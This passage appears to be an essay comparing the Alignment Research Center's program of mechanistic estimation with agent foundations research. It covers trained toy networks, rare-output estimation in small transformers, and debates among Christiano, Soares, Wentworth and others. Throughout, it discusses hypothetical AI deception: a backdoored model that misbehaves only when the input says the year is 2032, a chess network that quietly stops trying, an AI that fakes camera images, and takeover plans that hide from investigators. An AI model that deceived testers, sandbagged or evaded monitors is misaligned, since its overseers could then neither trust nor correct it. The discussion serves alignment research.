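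The network with 432 weights has too many regions for this method, so the researchers looked for neurons whose function they could recognize. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. At each step, one takes the sum of the pair's old values, and the other takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For a list that begins 2, 5, 3, the first neuron's values are 0, 2, 5 and the second's are 2, 3, 0. Their sum is 2, 5, 5, which is the largest number at each point. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum, and in two cases this maximum leaves out one earlier number. Such maxima are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. The researchers designed a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

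The trained network has only 16 neurons. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, with more serious errors for more complex neurons, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis. ARC therefore understands part of the network but can't use that understanding to estimate its accuracy well. It has asked other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and would consider one a major breakthrough. Matching sampling is hard because a thousand runs take only about three million multiplications and give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. To stop a lucky guess from counting as success, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

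Several readers have tried. One found simple formulas that closely fit the values of four neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network, and that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. These readers learned much of this by watching the network run, but ARC's test requires deducing such patterns from the weights. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a third reader reported calculating an accuracy of 95.3019% from the weights, exactly matching the figure from sampling. An independent calculation would rarely agree so closely, since even a sample of a million random lists has an uncertainty of about 0.02 percentage points. The reader may have classified the errors in a sample instead of deducing how common they are, but the code is private.

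In the same discussion, Christiano wrote about ARC's attempts at explanation, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He added that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. He was presumably not counting the two manual analyses, since he wants methods that a computer can apply to networks of any size.

### Why training makes estimation harder

ARC's algorithm for wide random networks does not carry over to trained ones. As ARC explains, it starts by assuming that the activity in each layer follows a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from one. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important. Suppose two numbers inside a network are each +1 or −1 at random, and a third is their product. No two of the three are correlated, so an estimate based on covariances gives 0 for the average product of all three, although that product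 is always 1.

Among 256 neurons, there are about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four that might be linked in this way. Random weights make these links weak, so an estimator can ignore most of the larger groups. For trained weights, ARC hopes that advice can specify which links to track, and that software can update the advice after every step of gradient descent. The advice might describe a more structured distribution of random weights, under which the trained weights would look typical. The old method might then work with this distribution in place of the bell curve. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the important structure could then be in the scrambled result instead of the weights.

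ARC listed trained networks with two layers among the cases where it made progress in 2025. But the 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* leaves partly trained networks to future work.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Language models are far larger than anything in AlgZoo, but researchers can ask narrower questions about them than how they work. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare output. They used one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score each token in their vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

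Wu and Hilton chose a target token to stand in for a catastrophe and asked how often a model would give it the highest score on random text of a certain kind, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the targets' probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never find the target.

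Two of their methods use importance sampling, favoring tokens that raise the target's score. If this makes an input 500,000 times more common, each appearance counts as 1/500,000. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two methods use numbers from inside the model. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more ambitious one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activity just before the final scores on 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then applies the presumption of independence, treating the parts as independent and combining every first part with every second part, which gives about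 4.3 billion artificial records. Sorting the parts makes it possible to count the records that produce the target without checking each one. About 10,000 inputs are enough to detect an event with a probability of one in 100 million if both parts contribute equally to the target, but the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling if only one part matters.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The averages over eight kinds of text were:

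| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess shows roughly what ordinary sampling could achieve. Importance sampling performed best at every size. Quadratic logit decomposition also beat the constant guess, but its advantage fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. It stayed behind importance sampling even when Wu and Hilton gave it many more inputs, which suggests that the two parts are not independent.

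The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, which some methods often returned, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a penalty that stays finite at zero, so they needed no adjustment. They also tested a new method that approaches a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activity inside the model, draws samples from it, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, generates more like them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If half the samples are kept at each stage, 27 stages are enough to reach a probability below one in 100 million.

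The new method came first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling lost its lead because it often failed to find any input that triggered the rarest targets. But the new method made some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal text, because its fitted distribution did not match the extremes of the real one.

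None of these methods is mechanistic by ARC's current standard. The two best methods that use the model's internal activity still measure that activity by running the model, and they examine only the end of the network. These experiments show that the presumption of independence can help with rare events in trained transformers, but not that anyone can estimate the probability of such events from the weights. The events were also artificial, since a developer worried about a single token could block it.

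ARC still prefers to look inside the model because a search for bad inputs may fail if the model acts to avoid detection. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that behaves badly only when its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from that year, but it might detect inconsistencies. They could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few newspapers are convincing by chance. Testers would not have to find the convincing ones if an estimator could work out from the model's internal structure that three neurons, each checking a different detail, cause bad behavior when they all fire together.

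### Facts that the weights cannot explain

All of these experiments used inputs from a known distribution, but the text people send to a language model does not come from one. The researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thought the agenda was most likely to fail on this point.

A language model learns to follow "Barack" with "Obama", but the reasons for this pattern are in politics and history, not in its weights. ARC calls such a pattern an empirical regularity, and any explanation of the network has to take it as given.

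The danger is that a developer could accept "the model behaves well whenever someone tests it" as one more such pattern. The explanation would then account for the good behavior without showing whether the model was honest or behaved well only because it expected to be checked.

One can define realistic inputs formally by having another neural network generate them from random numbers. Every question about the model then becomes a mathematical one. But the generating network also has to learn from real data, so its weights contain the same unexplained facts. An ARC researcher had hoped to postpone this problem, but after discussing it with others he agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it. He did not think it was harder than formalizing heuristic explanations, and he expected it to become more concrete once ARC had formalized them.

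### Falling apples and the orbiting Moon

In 2025 ARC planned to have a search build up the explanation during training, using a fixed percentage of the training compute. A score would reward the search for explaining the most important things first, and ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between facts to explain and facts to accept. Capacity allocation is the problem of making the search use its limited compute on the right things.

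The former researcher illustrated the difficulty with a model that uses two facts, that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. An explanation that derives both from gravity seems better than one that merely lists them. But a score that rewarded this would make the search try to rediscover Newton's physics, which is not part of the model. Discoveries like that could take any amount of computation, and the search might run out before it reached the parts of the model that matter for deception. If the score didn't reward deeper explanations, the search might never look for the reason the model behaves well in tests.

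Leaving out everything about the outside world would not solve the problem. A model's own workings may raise endless questions that the model can't answer, as human psychology does for people. Some facts about the world also matter for safety. If a model would seize power on seeing a certain signal, for example, the danger would depend on how likely that signal was to appear. ARC answered at the time that an explanation needs to include only the information the model has. The former researcher could not see what this meant in practice, and pointed out that it makes little sense to ask what a tiny network for finding the second-largest number "understands".

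ARC also considered working backward from a slow but reliable catastrophe detector. A weaker, trusted model might serve as the detector if it had plenty of time to think about each action. The search for explanations would then cover only the parts of the powerful model that affect the detector's verdict. This could make capacity allocation easier, but the former researcher knew of no method for tracing the verdict back to those parts.

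One reader thought the objection proved too much, since gradient descent already solves a similar problem without anyone specifying which patterns to store as bare facts and which to compress into rules. A model trained this way stores "Obama follows Barack" as a bare fact and compresses many observations of falling fruit into a general rule, because doing so lowers the loss. A well-chosen score for explanations might sort patterns the same way. The explanation would not treat deception as a bare fact, because deception involves reasoning inside the model.

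The former researcher was not persuaded. Gradient descent only has to learn what improves the model's performance, but ARC's search has to uncover scheming even when this doesn't help explain that performance, while ignoring countless other details that are equally unhelpful. He did not see how any score could distinguish scheming from those other details.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer seemed to need capacity allocation of this kind. ARC's restated goal is to explain everything in a purely computational system, even the value of a queen in chess. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC wants to derive that figure from the two players and the rules, more accurately than it could by playing out a set of games.

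The explanation describes only structure, and the estimator works out the rest as it gets more compute, so unimportant details don't take up space in the explanation. In the network with 432 weights, for instance, the explanation might record that two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. The estimator could then calculate how often two numbers being close leads to a mistake.

Real data requires a further step, in which a separate part of the system would learn facts about the data by predicting it, much as ordinary machine learning does. ARC would take these facts as given and derive the model's behavior from them and the weights. For example, one fact could be that a calculator returns correct answers, so the explanation would not have to include how the calculator works.

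This part of the system would be biased toward simple facts, and Christiano uses that bias to distinguish the two troubling examples. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and corresponds to a tiny share of the model's weights. "The model always behaves nicely" is short in English, but an exact version has to describe the model, so it is about as complicated as the model itself. It would be a fact about the data only if the data came from a very odd process that picks an input, runs the model on it, and discards the input if the model misbehaves. No ordinary learning method would favor that hypothesis. Good behavior would therefore have to be derived from simpler facts and from how the model works, and ARC hopes that deception would show up in that derivation.

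The argument seems to require a barrier between the two parts of the system, because if the part that learns about data could refer to the model's weights without adding length, the odd hypothesis would become short. Christiano accepts that separating what one learns about the data from what one learns about the model's machinery still takes real work, though he considers the distinction itself fairly clear.

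Capacity allocation also remains a problem when deciding which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. Training changes a model only to lower its loss, so he expects these facts to include everything about the world that the model could have learned. On this account, falling apples and the orbiting Moon could stay two separate facts, as they are in the model. The former researcher replied that he was no longer close enough to ARC's work to engage with this proposal.

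### What has been tried

Michael Winer of ARC thinks it is safe to learn about the data from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. His reason is that gradient descent has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world that way.

His simplest case is an input that follows a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown average. One can estimate the average from samples of the input, then calculate what the model does on that curve. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and the model does something dangerous whenever its input exceeds 4, which happens about three times in 100,000. From a thousand samples, one can estimate the average to within about 0.03, and so calculate the probability of danger to within about 13%. Running the model on the same thousand samples would most likely produce no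 dangerous cases. Counting dangerous cases would take about 1.8 million samples to be as accurate.

Nearly all of this gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs were more common than in a bell curve, the calculation could be badly wrong, and a thousand samples might not reveal it. Hilton's team had a similar problem when they fitted bell curves to the scores inside language models, because the curves fit poorly at the extremes, where rare events occur. Real text is much harder to describe than a single number, so assumptions about its distribution are more likely to be wrong.

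Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he now sees the remaining problems as well-defined technical questions. Christiano describes real data as a second phase of the project and thinks ARC could test his answer quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. So far, that part of his reply is a plan supported by simple examples.

The computational part has more support, but most of it comes from wide random networks, where the estimator needs no explanation. People have worked out explanations of two very small trained networks by hand, but ARC has no general method for building an explanation during training. Christiano acknowledges that his reply moves the difficulty to these earlier steps. The network with 432 weights is a test of these steps that involves no facts about the world, and ARC still cannot estimate its accuracy from the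 weights as efficiently as by running it.

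## Can the explanation program do without a theory of agency?

If nobody can explain a network's behavior without knowing what a goal is, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to solve a central problem of agent foundations first, so its own problem could not be the easier of the two. ARC's statement of its purpose gives some reason to worry about this, because it refers to trying, helping and manipulating, which are all things that agents do. ARC writes that it is hard to understand or control what machine learning systems are "trying" to do, and that it wants models to be helpful and honest and not to manipulate people.

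### Explanations that pass through goals

The former ARC researcher who doubts the agenda calls this problem teleological explanation, which means explaining something by its purpose. For example, he expects to find food in a shop because its employees are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He argues that events in a world full of agents have no other concise explanation, so a formal explanation of what an AI brings about will also include steps like this.

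But such a step is useless for the AI that guards a diamond in front of a camera. Someone could explain the picture on the screen by saying that the AI wants the camera to show a diamond and is very good at getting what it wants. If the AI succeeds 99.9% of the time, this explanation predicts a diamond on the screen with 99.9% probability, whether the AI locks the vault or puts a photograph in front of the lens. An explanation that followed the physical steps, from the lock to the diamond to the light entering the camera, would fit only the case where the AI locks the vault.

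ARC may be able to rule out explaining the AI's behavior by its purposes while still explaining everyone else's that way. For example, "shop employees restock the shelves" could presumably be one of the simple facts about the outside world that Christiano's 2026 plan takes as given. But the problem remains if the AI hires people to look after the vault or designs a second AI to do it. The picture then depends on how these helpers do their job, and "they are competent and do what they are told" is consistent with both a safe diamond and a faked picture.

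Christiano agreed that the case of a second AI is a problem. He replied that the first AI would also be unsure whether the AI it had built was aligned, and that ARC can't guarantee that an aligned AI will manage to align its successors. ARC would try to give the first AI good alignment techniques, just as it tries to give them to human researchers.

### Why agency might have to come first

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) makes a more general case, based on Goodhart's law. In one story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded it for total weight and got nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure fails once someone optimizes for it hard enough, and gives the example of a secure device that might leak its secrets by radio.

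The radio signal can have zero correlation with the secret and still reveal it. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 shows that the secret is 0. The engineers should instead require zero mutual information, which means that the probabilities of the possible secrets stay the same whatever the signal is. No eavesdropper can then learn anything about the secret from the signal, however clever they are. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name".

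Wentworth then considers training an AI on human labels of good and bad outcomes. This can go wrong because people label some bad outcomes as good, so the AI learns to produce things that only look good. Even with perfect labels, the AI may learn a goal that matches them in training but not elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, but humans use condoms. Wentworth thinks a True Name for human values, or for a substitute such as "do what I mean", could solve the problem of bad labels. To address wrong goals, he wants True Names for optimizers and goals, so that someone could inspect a trained system for an optimizer with the wrong goal. Looking for these definitions leads to the open problems of agency, such as world models and counterfactuals.

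Wentworth acknowledges that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competitive markets produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong, because they couldn't tell which parts mattered. In alignment, both kinds of failure look fine at first.

ARC's plan also involves strong optimization, because a developer would train the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe was small. Training could lower this estimate by making catastrophes rarer or by making the estimator wrong, for example by creating links between neurons that the estimator treats as independent. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. He answered that a score based on the model's mechanism, unlike one based on its behavior in training, can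 reflect what the model would do outside training. He added that ARC would still have to check its methods against a model that wanted a good score as a step toward taking over. This is still a plan, because ARC hasn't yet built the estimator it would check.

Soares made a different objection in 2022, when he reviewed many alignment plans and judged that most avoided the hardest part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn" at some point, when an AI's abilities will extend quickly to many new areas but the good behavior it learned in training will not. He thinks nobody knows how to keep an AI directed at any chosen goal through such a change, even if the goal is as simple as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

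Soares counted ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge among the plans that assume this problem away or avoid it. He presented the work through a dialogue with an imaginary supporter and warned that he was probably misunderstanding parts of the plans he discussed. In his version, developers train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, assuming that gradient descent can decode whatever it can create. Soares objected that the AI's largest gains might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technological knowledge accumulated in culture and not in genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI quickly by adjusting its weights.

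Soares also expected the AI's concepts to become unreadable. Someone who had scanned animal brains throughout evolution might be able to decode the visual cortex but still be unable to read a human's thoughts about topology. A reporter that could still read the AI's concepts would have to be very capable itself, so developers would face the same problem of keeping the reporter honest. He concluded that the proposal was mostly "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

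One of ARC's researchers replied that eliciting latent knowledge was not meant to solve the sharp left turn. ARC did not plan to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. ARC wanted answers to narrower questions that would be enough to judge how good an action's consequences would be.

Christiano thought the objections were too vague, but he also answered them in substance. He argued that the reporter would start out accurate and ARC would only have to keep it accurate through each small step of gradient descent, so the reporter would not have to decode an alien mind from scratch. He had also considered ways an AI might improve without gradient descent. If it ran its own search for good strategies, for instance, he thought aligning that search would be much like aligning gradient descent. If it worked out better ways to think, he hoped that an aligned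 AI would try to stay aligned.

That last hope depends on an agent keeping its goal while it changes itself. This is close to the problem of trusting a successor, which agent foundations researchers have solved only under strong assumptions. Christiano did not claim to have solved it, but proposed treating such an AI as we treat future generations, who will face new alignment problems that we can only try to prepare them for.

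How much this matters depends on how likely a sharp left turn is, which researchers disagree about. One researcher, whose views Soares had presented in a dialogue, gave Soares's picture a probability of perhaps 20%, and another called the sharp left turn unlikely. If most of an AI's abilities keep coming from training, ARC can follow them as they form.

Soares was also judging an earlier version of ARC's program. He wrote that he would count interpretability research as a real attempt at the hard problem if researchers aimed to understand an AI well enough to reshape it. ARC's present goal of capturing all the structure a network has learned is close to that aim, and Christiano compares it to the most ambitious kind of interpretability. Soares doubted that such work would succeed, but he was hardly more hopeful about agent foundations. He praised some MIRI-supported researchers for working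 on the right problem, but estimated that they would need a century at the pace of the previous decade.

### A chess player that stops trying

Christiano's main reply is that an estimator can account for the effects of a goal without any concept of goals. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how anyone would recognize that a chess-playing network had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that a developer would ask how likely the network was to win a particular game, and that the estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying, even though the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output.

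Suppose a network normally beats an opponent 90% of the time. In one game in 100,000, a rare opening appears, and the network then plays random legal moves and wins only 2% of the time. This lowers its overall success rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A test of 10,000 games has only about a 10% chance of including the opening, and a single loss would not attract attention.

Now suppose an explanation of the network records that a few neurons respond to this opening and switch off the part of the network that compares moves. For a game that begins this way, the estimator could proceed as follows:

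1. Calculate from the weights that these neurons will be active.
2. Calculate that the comparison of moves will then have no effect, so all legal moves will be about equally likely.
3. Use the rules of chess and an explanation of the opponent to estimate how often random moves win.
4. Return 2% instead of 90%.

The calculation uses only the weights, the opponent and the rules, so it doesn't depend on whether someone describes these neurons as making the network give up. Christiano also expects good explanations to help people find positions where a network fails, by identifying what its success depends on and looking for cases where that condition doesn't hold. A developer could therefore discover the problem before the opening came up in a game.

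A low estimate could mean that the network gives up or that it never learned to handle the position. The reader suggested looking for changes to the network that would raise its chance of winning. In this example, the developer could get a second estimate with the few neurons switched off. If the estimate rose from 2% to 90%, the network evidently had the ability to win and wasn't using it. That is close to what people mean by "not trying", and this test doesn't require a definition of a goal.

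Christiano applies the same idea to an AI that tries to seize power. A developer would ask how likely something is to look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when the AI starts trying to take over, because its plan makes such a discovery more likely. The method fails if the AI takes over in a way that an investigation would miss. The developer could instead ask what people would find if they shut down all the AIs and carried out a major investigation at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, though he admits that even these would be far from bulletproof.

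Chess avoids this difficulty because the rules determine who won, whatever the players or spectators believe. A takeover has no such rules, so investigators can only report what people observe, which a capable AI may control. The chess example supports Christiano's claim that an estimator does not need the concept of trying, but the example relies on a precise definition of winning.

### Something to align to

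Michael Winer of ARC lists such a definition among the ingredients ARC's plan needs, under the heading "something to align to". He wants a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function may be far too slow to use in practice. An estimator can then predict the model's average score, but someone still has to choose the function.

In the simplest version of the plan, a catastrophe detector fills this role. ARC suggests that the detector could be a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether a model's outputs are suspicious. The probability of catastrophe would then be a precise quantity, because "catastrophe" would mean whatever the group reported as one. But if the group made a systematic mistake, the developer would train the model to exploit it. This is the first problem in *Why Agent Foundations?*, except that the labelers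 are AIs instead of humans.

Winer points out that no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well. He thinks the best current plans combine corrigibility, which he describes as deferring to the user's future self, with indirect normativity, which means deferring to the model's estimate of what an idealized future self would want. In the modest version he finds most plausible, the AI would keep the user safe, help them learn about the world, and leave hard questions to their future self.

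This gives the AI a new way to cheat. Suppose the user will judge in a year how well things have gone. The AI can get a good verdict by making things go well or by influencing the user to see them favorably. Winer calls distinguishing these a real technical problem. Stating the problem exactly would require defining which influences on a person count as helping them learn and which count as manipulation. That seems to require part of a theory of agency, with the human as the agent. Wentworth includes human values and corrigibility among the concepts that might need a True Name, so he and Winer are largely asking for the same thing.

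Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He suspects ARC could use its tools, if they work at all, to train a model to defer in either way. But ARC hasn't worked out how, and he expects it won't be able to test such techniques for years. The work requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent understanding of the rest of the field, and few people have both.

Winer also lists an optional ingredient called mechanistic anomaly detection, which is ARC's idea of using an explanation of normal behavior to notice when a good result came about in some other way. It could distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because the AI has hacked the cameras to show smiling people. Winer thinks this would solve deceptive alignment, but nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone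 else at ARC can. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models get a low loss.

Christiano describes a similar gap. ARC now studies computations, where every question has an exact meaning, and plans to move on to observable events, which are still fairly easy to define. Hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, are hard to define. He hopes to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain patterns in what people observe, but he calls his ideas "far from a complete story". Soares also used diamond as his example of a simple target that nobody can reliably give to an AI. The two disagree about how to make progress, but both consider the problem unsolved.

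Another reader in the same discussion described a small experiment with a probe, a simple program that reads a fact from a network's internal activity. The reader trained the probe to tell whether one equation implied another. It worked well when all the examples had the same format, but did little better than chance when the same kind of fact was expressed in a different format. A probe learns from examples, so this doesn't test the kind of explanation ARC wants. But ARC would face a similar question about any structure that seemed to represent a diamond, because the structure might instead represent pictures of diamonds or the habits of the people who labeled them.

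Another critic doubts that the right target can be found inside a network, arguing that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and their circumstances. Whether an employee acted as a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the situation had changed. A complete account of the employee's brain would not settle these questions. The critic accepts that explanations could help verify narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without asking. The objection to ARC's full plan is fair, but it also applies to agent foundations, because a general theory of agents would not reveal what a particular manager meant.

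### What remains of the theory of agency

Explaining a network does not seem to require a theory of agency, but ARC's full plan for alignment requires solving part of that problem. If a network contains something like an agent, an estimator has to calculate its effects, but ARC can do this without defining what an agent is or deciding whether a bacterium or a thermostat counts as one. For the same reason, ARC may not need the True Names of goals and optimizers that Wentworth wants for inspecting trained systems. This depends on having an estimator that works for trained networks, which ARC has not yet achieved.

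The five-and-ten problem, which arises when an agent reasons about its own choice, also matters less to ARC. ARC's estimator examines a program other than itself, so the question of what the network would do on a given input has a definite answer even if that input never occurs. A question about a hypothetical investigation is harder because someone has to specify the rest of the hypothetical world, but the specification doesn't have to include the estimator's own decision.

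ARC is postponing the choice of a target and the problem of referring to hidden facts. This is a sensible research strategy, since a perfect target would be of little use to ARC without an estimator, but it is risky if time is short. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down, while Winer expects to wait years before ARC can test ways of choosing a target. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to judge whether those AIs had chosen a good target, with no agreed definition of one.

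ARC may also need a theory of how agents trust and change one another. An explanation of a network's weights covers what that network does, but not how an AI it designs will behave or whether the network's goals will survive a new way of thinking it discovers after training. ARC could also analyze the new system if it were given access while the system was being built. Otherwise, ARC would have to rely on the first AI to want an aligned successor and know how to build one. Agent foundations researchers study this situation when they ask how an agent can trust a successor.

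## How can each program tell whether it is failing?

ARC can detect some failures quickly, because anyone can measure an estimator's error and how much compute it uses on a given network, and check whether it beats sampling. Agent foundations researchers can also discover that an idea fails. The five-and-ten problem ruled out one sensible-looking rule for making choices, and Löb's theorem ruled out the obvious way for an agent to trust its successor. But the field has no agreed criterion of success, so researchers may prove a new theorem without knowing whether it brings a theory of agency closer.

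ARC's counterexamples are also limited because they refute only particular proposals, not the program as a whole. In 2024, a general criterion for estimators gave nonsensical results on a two-by-two matrix, and ARC then looked for another goal. It chose to compete with sampling in 2025 and restated its aims again in 2026. Each change was a reasonable response to what ARC had learned, but researchers who can replace their goal after every failure never have to conclude that the program has failed. ARC has less room to do this because Christiano promised to explain everything in a purely computational system.

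### The dispute over concreteness

In 2022, Christiano and Soares disagreed about how to recognize failure, in the discussion under Soares's review of alignment plans. Christiano thinks researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those. At the time, ARC was writing algorithms for eliciting an AI's knowledge and looking for cases where the algorithms would do the wrong thing. It also imagined specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training. The AI might have an accurate causal model of the world, follow longer chains of deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. If a plan failed in one of these cases, ARC added the gap to its list of problems.

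Christiano did not think Soares's warning about a "sharp left turn" could be used this way. He saw it as a rough intuition that had not yet been tested much against experience or formal reasoning. He wanted to know what the AI would be computing when its good behavior stopped generalizing, so that ARC could check its methods against that computation. He conceded that Soares could reasonably call ARC's own hopes too vague to engage with.

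Soares instead judged research by whether it would solve the hard problem if it achieved its stated goals. He thought most alignment research would fail this test. He had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. Some people had told him they would change their minds if language models proved mysteriously bad at learning to answer ethical questions. He replied that his view did not predict this, and that he expected little more advance evidence than people already had. If he is right, researchers who wait for a concrete failure will see it too late. But his view is also hard to test, because it predicts so little that people could check beforehand.

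Wentworth objected that Christiano's method assumes stating the problem precisely is not the hard part. If it is, researchers who work only on what they can already state will fail. He compared Christiano to someone who says we have no idea whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete.

Christiano answered that "concrete" did not mean "formal". He wanted people to give examples of a difficulty, show where it would defeat a particular plan, and change their minds if that turned out to be wrong. He imagined a cryptographer who notices that an attacker can secretly relay messages between two people, and who proposes a better way to distribute keys. A skeptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Better key distribution would not make the internet secure, but Christiano thought only the cryptographer was making progress. He would take a general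 obstacle more seriously if people had noticed it while studying many failed plans. He thought existing plans failed for more basic reasons, so nobody had an example of one that failed only because of a sharp left turn.

Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both problems and solutions, though another researcher suggested that they wanted concrete solutions while he wanted concrete problems. He expected them to say that he was concrete only about unimportant parts of the problem and kept pushing the real difficulty into whatever in his plans was still vague. ARC does run this risk because it has postponed choosing a target for AI systems and working out how to refer to hidden facts. It could get better scores on random networks even if one of these problems were insoluble.

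### A funder's assessment

In 2017 the leader of technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant, assessed the core of MIRI's agent foundations research. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI that they could not describe well enough to trust. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. The simple version he found most convincing was that basic science has often paid off when people pursued something that confused them, as Einstein and Turing did, and that even a small mistake in an advanced AI could be catastrophic.

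He found little evidence that the results would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than that. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to review five MIRI papers. Some reviewers were impressed by particular results, but the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI.

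He recognized that a lack of enthusiasm among experts is weak evidence. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social barriers and poor communication. He did not attribute the computer scientists' response to the same causes, because they seemed to have understood the papers and had shown more interest in other topics MIRI proposed.

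He also said he would be most likely to change his mind if someone successfully applied this kind of theory to existing AI systems. This gives agent foundations a test that it could visibly pass or fail, and it has not clearly passed so far. Richens and colleagues came close when they found a procedure for extracting a model of the world from an agent's choices, but the procedure rests on a theorem about capable agents, not on a complete account of how an agent should reason.

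His forecast was right about the kind of AI that developers would build. He expected the theory to be less applicable if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017, and today's leading systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. He put more hope in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Developers now rely heavily on human text and feedback, but Christiano wrote in 2026 that modern AI systems are still not aligned with what people intend, so it is unclear whether this alternative is good enough.

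### Do experiments matter for a theory of agency?

Altair doubts that such tests are relevant to his work. In 2025 he wrote that he found it hard even to think of how experiments would bear on it, and he compared being asked about them to being asked why he hadn't soldered up a prototype. Nobody can experiment on very powerful agents, because they don't exist yet. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. In his view, people needed some experience of computing to think of computability theory, but they didn't need experiments to develop it.

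A critic replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against the world. Most elegant mathematics never describes anything real, and people are misled because they hear only about the famous exceptions. The critic added that researchers already have somewhat agentic systems to study, since they can easily question AI models and observe human beings. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to describe the first dangerous AI. The critic most wanted to know how well "agent" describes such systems. People behave like ideal agents in some respects and not in others, so a theory that ignores the difference could be mathematically correct and still not describe them.

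Another reader thought the critic was unfair to theory. Galileo, Einstein and Turing all developed fundamental concepts largely by thinking, and Schrödinger predicted that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal". The reader added that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic answered that the purpose of experiments is to rule out bad ideas, and that the famous theories lasted because scientists later tested them.

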